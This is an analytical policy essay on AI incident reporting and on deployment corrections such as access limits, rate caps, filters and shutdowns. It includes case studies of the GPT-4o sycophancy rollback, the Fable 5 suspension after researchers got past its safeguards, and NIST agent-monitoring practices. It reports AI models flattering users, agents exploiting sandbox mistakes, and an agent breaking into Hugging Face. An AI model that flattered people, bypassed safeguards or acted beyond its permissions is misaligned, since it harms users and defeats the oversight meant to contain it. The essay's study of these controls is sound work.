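The American laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this threshold leaves out much of the danger. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want regulators to consider how independently a system acts, what tools it has and where people use it, and to collect reports from every company in the supply chain. They say the RAISE Act requires regular audits, which are not in the final version, but this error doesn't affect their point about the threshold.

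Suppose a model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a harness added after training improves its performance on some tasks as much as using five times the training compute would. That gain is lower than most of Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates for post-training enhancements. On those tasks, the system performs like a plain model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but its developer has no duty to report anything in California or New York.

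These requirements cover almost no modified copies. In both states, a *frontier developer* is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, so a person who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it with far less compute is not one. The Commission's guidelines similarly treat someone who modifies another company's model as its developer only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute, and fine-tuning usually takes less than 1%. The original developer may keep its duties, but it cannot report on modified copies it never sees.

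California's legislature left out smaller developers to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, and said that later legislation might have to include them. In the meantime, it encourages voluntary reports about other models. The concern about cost is fair, because someone has to decide whether each odd result is reportable, and a company with ten employees has no compliance department. Matias and Zhang reply that the government could pay for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. A short common form would probably cut much of the cost of filing, but not of investigating.

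The volume of reports is a more serious objection. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. If a near-miss rule produced 20,000 reports a year and an official spent three hours on each, the work would take 60,000 hours a year, which is more than 30 full-time jobs. DIGIT had just hired its first employee. Real warnings could easily go unread among so many reports, and companies might report everything so that nobody could accuse them of hiding something. Extending the rule to every smaller developer, host and deployer would make this worse.

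Capability reports could also leak. An incident report usually describes damage that has already happened, while a capability report may contain a method that others could copy. Both California and New York may pass incident reports to other government bodies, and each extra copy increases the chance of a leak. This risk justifies limiting what capability reports contain, but it is a poor reason to have none, since the developer and the finder already know the method and the regulator doesn't.

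These objections are strongest against a duty to report every near miss at every company. They are much weaker against a duty to report confirmed, dangerous capabilities in a few fields, such as biological weapons and hacking, whatever the size of the model. The narrower duty would produce far fewer reports, and the first report could be short, giving the model version, the kind of ability and the strength of the evidence. The regulator would ask for the harness only if it decided to investigate.

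## What can be done once a capability is found

A developer that confirms the microbiologist's toxin finding must decide what to do about a model already on sale. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2023) sets out the options. The term means any step that restricts a released model, from banning one user to destroying the weights. The framework covers only models that stay on servers the developer or a partner controls.

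### Five kinds of correction

The examples in this table come from the paper. The last column applies them to the microbiologist's harness, which searches papers and lets the model check its own answers.

| Correction | Examples | Likely effect on the toxin harness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Ban some accounts, or keep access only for approved ones | Toxicologists keep access, but so might a poisoner with false credentials |
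| Limits on rate | Cap the number of prompts, or of calls to other software | Slows a harness that needs many attempts |
| Limits on features | Filter answers, stop customers fine-tuning, shorten the text a model can process | Blocks help with the toxin, and some honest research |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut off browsing and other tools | Weakens the harness, though its builder can paste in the papers herself |
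| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power off the servers, delete the weights | Ends this model's help, and every customer loses the model |

Rate limits are useful against capabilities that take many attempts to succeed. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt takes 20 prompts. A cap of 1,000 prompts a day allows 50 attempts, so a success takes 20 days on average. Someone with 20 accounts would need only one day on average, so the cap works only if the developer can tell that one person holds all 20.

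The list of feature limits includes training the model to drop a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the usual method, rewarding answers that people prefer, steers a model away from using an ability but does not remove it. A little fine-tuning can undo this training, so a developer that relies on it should also restrict fine-tuning.

### One finding through the four stages

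O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up, a sequence they adapted from computer security.

Before anyone finds a dangerous capability, the developer writes down the dangers it is watching for, the evidence that would trigger a response, and who may order one. For biological weapons, the paper's example of a trigger is clear evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless one that takes the same skills. For the toxin, the trigger might be that the developer's staff, using the same harness, get help that would take a beginner past a step where beginners normally fail. The developer also agrees on fallbacks with customers who cannot stop work. A hospital poison line that uses the model to look up antidotes might go on a list of approved users and keep its old reference database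 as a backup.

In the monitoring and analysis stage, the microbiologist's report reaches an analyst, who must judge whether it describes a real problem, an approved test or a mistake. Staff rebuild the microbiologist's harness and get the same result, which meets the trigger. The analyst tells the head of the security team, who calls the chief information security officer.

The security officer then decides how to respond, which begins the execution stage. O'Brien and colleagues leave it to each company to divide this authority, but suggest borrowing from Toyota, where any production line worker can pull a cord to stop the line. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, the senior executives are asleep at five in the morning, and the security team's leader shuts the model down following a written plan. In the toxin case, the officer limits the model to approved users, and staff contact the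 poison line first, then other customers and the relevant government agencies.

Everyone else would normally move to the previous model. But that model might give the same help in the same harness, so staff have to test it there first. If it gives the same help, ordinary customers have to use something weaker or wait.

These steps contain the problem but don't fix it. In the recovery stage, the developer builds a filter, asks outsiders to try to get around it with their own harnesses, and restores access only if they fail. It then works out why its original tests missed the ability, perhaps because they used the bare model, and warns its competitors. A customer with a guarantee of continuous service could press the developer to restore the model too early, so O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to include an exception for emergencies.

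Software can respond faster than people, but only to the signals it measures. In the same 5 a.m. scenario, a model gives irrelevant answers to 15% of requests, rising to 30% within an hour. People see only a tenth of those answers, because other programs use the rest. The automatic shutdown triggers when users mark 3% of all answers as unsatisfactory, so even if users complained about every irrelevant answer they saw, it would not trigger until near the end of the hour. A newly found capability would be even harder to catch this way, because a user who gets excellent help with a toxin has no reason to complain.

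All of this is a plan on paper, and the scenarios are fiction. Two real withdrawals show which parts of it are difficult.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

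OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, before release, some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand reported that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for flattery. It released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

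Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers. That seems right, particularly for the user trial, which measured whether people liked the answers. People often like flattery, so the trial was almost bound to favour a flattering model. OpenAI's early explanation of the cause was similar. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, which probably weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers have felt vaguely uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to say how much weight one such warning deserved. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on testers' judgement even when the numbers look good.

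The update changed the model's propensity without giving it a new ability. Rolling it back worked because the update had caused the fault and OpenAI still had the earlier version. A rollback would do much less about an ability that comes from a customer's harness, because the harness might work just as well with the earlier version.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both, barring Anthropic from giving access to foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States.

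Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls for this purpose, and noted Anthropic's complaint that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

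Of the five corrections, the government had asked for a limit on users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, which turned the limit into a shutdown. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored access the next day, so McCann (2026) counts 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

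Anthropic re-released the same model with changed safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and quicker warnings about misuse.

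Anthropic already knew that the model was very good at hacking, which was why it had built the safeguards. The Amazon researchers had found a gap in those safeguards, not a new capability. Anthropic argues that the gap was small. It says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit.

If that is right, the order took a product away from everybody to prevent something that customers could do with other products. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and repeating the reported results with weaker models doesn't show that the technique couldn't unlock anything worse. The better evidence is that researchers at CAISI, part of the department that imposed the controls, tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

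The dispute lasted partly because people had not agreed on how to measure how serious such a finding was. Anthropic has since proposed four questions, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The questions cover how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. They concern ways around safeguards, but they would work nearly as well for new capabilities. The microbiologist's harness would score high for what it adds to existing tools and low for breadth. Before publication, it would also be hard for others to find.

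### Head starts for defenders

A developer can also give early access to a model with a dangerous capability to the people who can fix the systems it threatens. Fortune (2026) quoted a leaked Anthropic draft that described this approach for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Early access would give organisations "a head start in improving the robustness of their codebases" before attackers had similar tools.

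In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Cisco, Google and JPMorgan Chase, to check their own code and open-source software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months. The length of that lead affects how many flaws can be repaired before then. A company that has 1,000 exploitable flaws and repairs 100 a month would still have 400 after six months and none after ten.

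The lead seems to have been near the short end of the range. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for hacking on the company's own scale, which does not compare the model with Mythos Preview.

The best measure of success would be how many serious flaws the partners repaired that attackers would otherwise have found, but this number is very hard to know. Partial evidence comes from October, when outside researchers used ChatGPT to build their chain of attacks on Google Chrome, about six months after Google received Mythos Preview. The head start had not removed every serious flaw from Chrome, one of the best-defended programs in the world. It may still have removed many, and new versions of Chrome bring new flaws.

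Giving defenders a head start also gives the AI companies a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes security firms scrambling for access after OpenAI made a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions for defenders. The companies choose who gets such models and also earn money from them. A small software firm that is left out is no safer, and attackers may turn to it because larger targets have fixed their flaws.

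Anthropic could offer this head start because it knew about the ability before general release. When an ability turns up later, attackers may already be using it, so the developer would have to restrict the model first and then let defenders back in ahead of everyone else. OpenAI similarly kept GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking features for trusted testers at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

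### The NIST, NSA and CISA practices

The voluntary practices that the three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 follow much the same sequence as O'Brien and colleagues' plan. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

To prepare, a company gives each agent only the access its task requires, runs it on machines that are discarded after one use, and sends any network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations. It should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in this setup. To detect trouble, it can plant *canaries*, such as a fake password that no agent would touch while doing its proper task. According to the Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should also have a policy for shutting agents down,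 including when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, and should preserve the weights and the test environment for investigators. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Before restarting, they should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work, and senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk.

The advice to preserve the weights conflicts with the most drastic of O'Brien and colleagues' corrections, which is to destroy them. Investigators need the model to find out what it can do, as METR discovered when it could not run the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Keeping the weights under guard is probably better in most cases, unless the developer doubts it can prevent theft.

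The practices are mainly for companies training and testing advanced agents, and they cover actions that nobody told the agents to take. They would have helped with the Hugging Face breach, but they offer little to a developer whose customer has found a dangerous use for a released model. NIST may fill part of this gap. It plans to update its general guide to computer security incidents, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a section on misuse and malfunction.

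The practices also do little for affected outsiders. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga estimates that about half of the roughly 30 episodes that four AI companies had disclosed since July reached an outside party. He advises potential victims to keep their own logs where no agent can alter them. His company sells security services, but the advice is sound, since Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack only because it had such records.

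### Keeping models internal

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about unreleased models far more capable than those on sale. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that the debate included whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* mentions a middle course, releasing models to a limited group of companies and researchers. The sources are anonymous, and the reports don't show how many employees hold each view.

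Keeping a model internal is already ordinary practice. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work. The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell.

If companies kept their best models internal, criminals could not use them, and a company could switch a model off without cutting off any customers. But most outside detection would end. Tu could not have tested an internal Claude model on bacterial proteins, and Pliny could not have given it ciphers. If the public used a model a million times a day, an ability that appears once in a million uses would probably show up on the first day. Employees who used the model 30,000 times a day would have about a 3% chance of seeing the ability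 on the first day, and would need about a month on average. A company that runs thousands of agents may reach a million uses quickly, but most of those uses would be for software and research.

If a company holds a model back from release, the remaining observers would be employees, embedded evaluators and government testers, and the company has some control over what all of them see. Outsiders might still learn of an ability if an internal agent damaged their systems. Anthropic itself has said that holding a model back does not guarantee safety, according to Daily Sabah. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since an unreleased model carried out most of it. Companies that withhold a model should ask their embedded evaluators to look for new capabilities as well as misbehaviour, because nobody else would be in a position to.

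### What corrections cost

Customers come to depend on a model, so corrections become harder with time. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had built anything on them. Anthropic also suspended Fable 5 after only three days on sale, and customers could still use Opus 4.8. Suspending a two-year-old model that runs hospital software would be much harder, yet by then somebody is likely to have built a new harness that gives the model surprising capabilities.

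A developer that withdraws a model may lose customers to a rival that has left the same capability in its own model. Withdrawal is also less useful in that case, because anyone who wants the capability can switch to the rival's model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share the losses through a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do. The club would need strict rules to stop members from claiming for withdrawing models that were failing anyway.

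Developers need several possible corrections, not just a shutdown, because some findings will be false alarms. If a correction costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *H*, it is worthwhile when the chance that the finding is real exceeds *C*/*H*. If the harm would be $500 million, a filter that costs customers $200,000 in blocked work is worthwhile above a 0.04% chance, while a suspension that costs $50 million is worthwhile only above 10%. A developer that thinks the microbiologist is 5% likely to be right should therefore add the filter that day and keep the model on sale while it checks. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for severe ones. The numbers in a real case would be guesses, and the threshold for suspension would be much lower for a danger that could kill thousands of people.

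### Open weights

None of the five corrections works on a model whose weights are public. The developer can take the files off its website, but it can't change or delete the copies people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework for this reason. In one of their scenarios, people use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on another company's closed model, and that company has to withdraw its product.

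Cloud companies could still limit some misuse, because most large-scale use of AI runs in their data centres. They could refuse to host a particular model or shut down a customer who misuses it. This would stop a business from offering the toxin harness to thousands of people, but it would not stop one person from running it on a good computer. Developers can also sell access to a model for a period, such as six months, before publishing its weights, so that outsiders have time to find abilities while the company can still act on them. This helps only with abilities found during that period, and harnesses will continue to improve afterwards.

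Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies have been warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that they stand to gain if those models face more scrutiny. Their opponents argue that broad access is essential for competition and scientific progress. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to check their claims about how dangerous particular models are, but nobody can recall published weights, whatever the companies' motives. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider the abilities that people will find later.

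### Lessons from health care and transport

Other industries have much longer experience of responding to reported dangers. In *Safe beyond sale*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) observe that incident reporting in health care works best when standard corrective actions accompany it. In transport, they credit monitoring and investigation by safety boards with sharply reducing deaths, but only in high-income countries. They give no figures and do not explain the difference between countries. A likely reason is that an investigation saves lives only if somebody has the money and authority to repair the road or ground the aircraft.

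Vaccine trials have one of the clearest links between reporting a problem and acting on it. O'Brien and colleagues describe how, when a participant falls ill, the investigator must tell the company, which must tell the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its recommendation. The process can be slow. For example, AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries to continue one of its COVID-19 trials.

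Nothing like this exists for AI models. In the Fable 5 case, a government department ordered the restriction and later lifted it, and no independent board judged the evidence in between. Such a board could have heard from the Amazon researchers and Anthropic, and might have asked for a better filter instead of a suspension. It would need a deadline, because an AI model can reach millions of people in the time a vaccine trial takes to enrol a few hundred.

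The AI industry has its own example of a report that was not followed by corrective action. OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alert in June, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.
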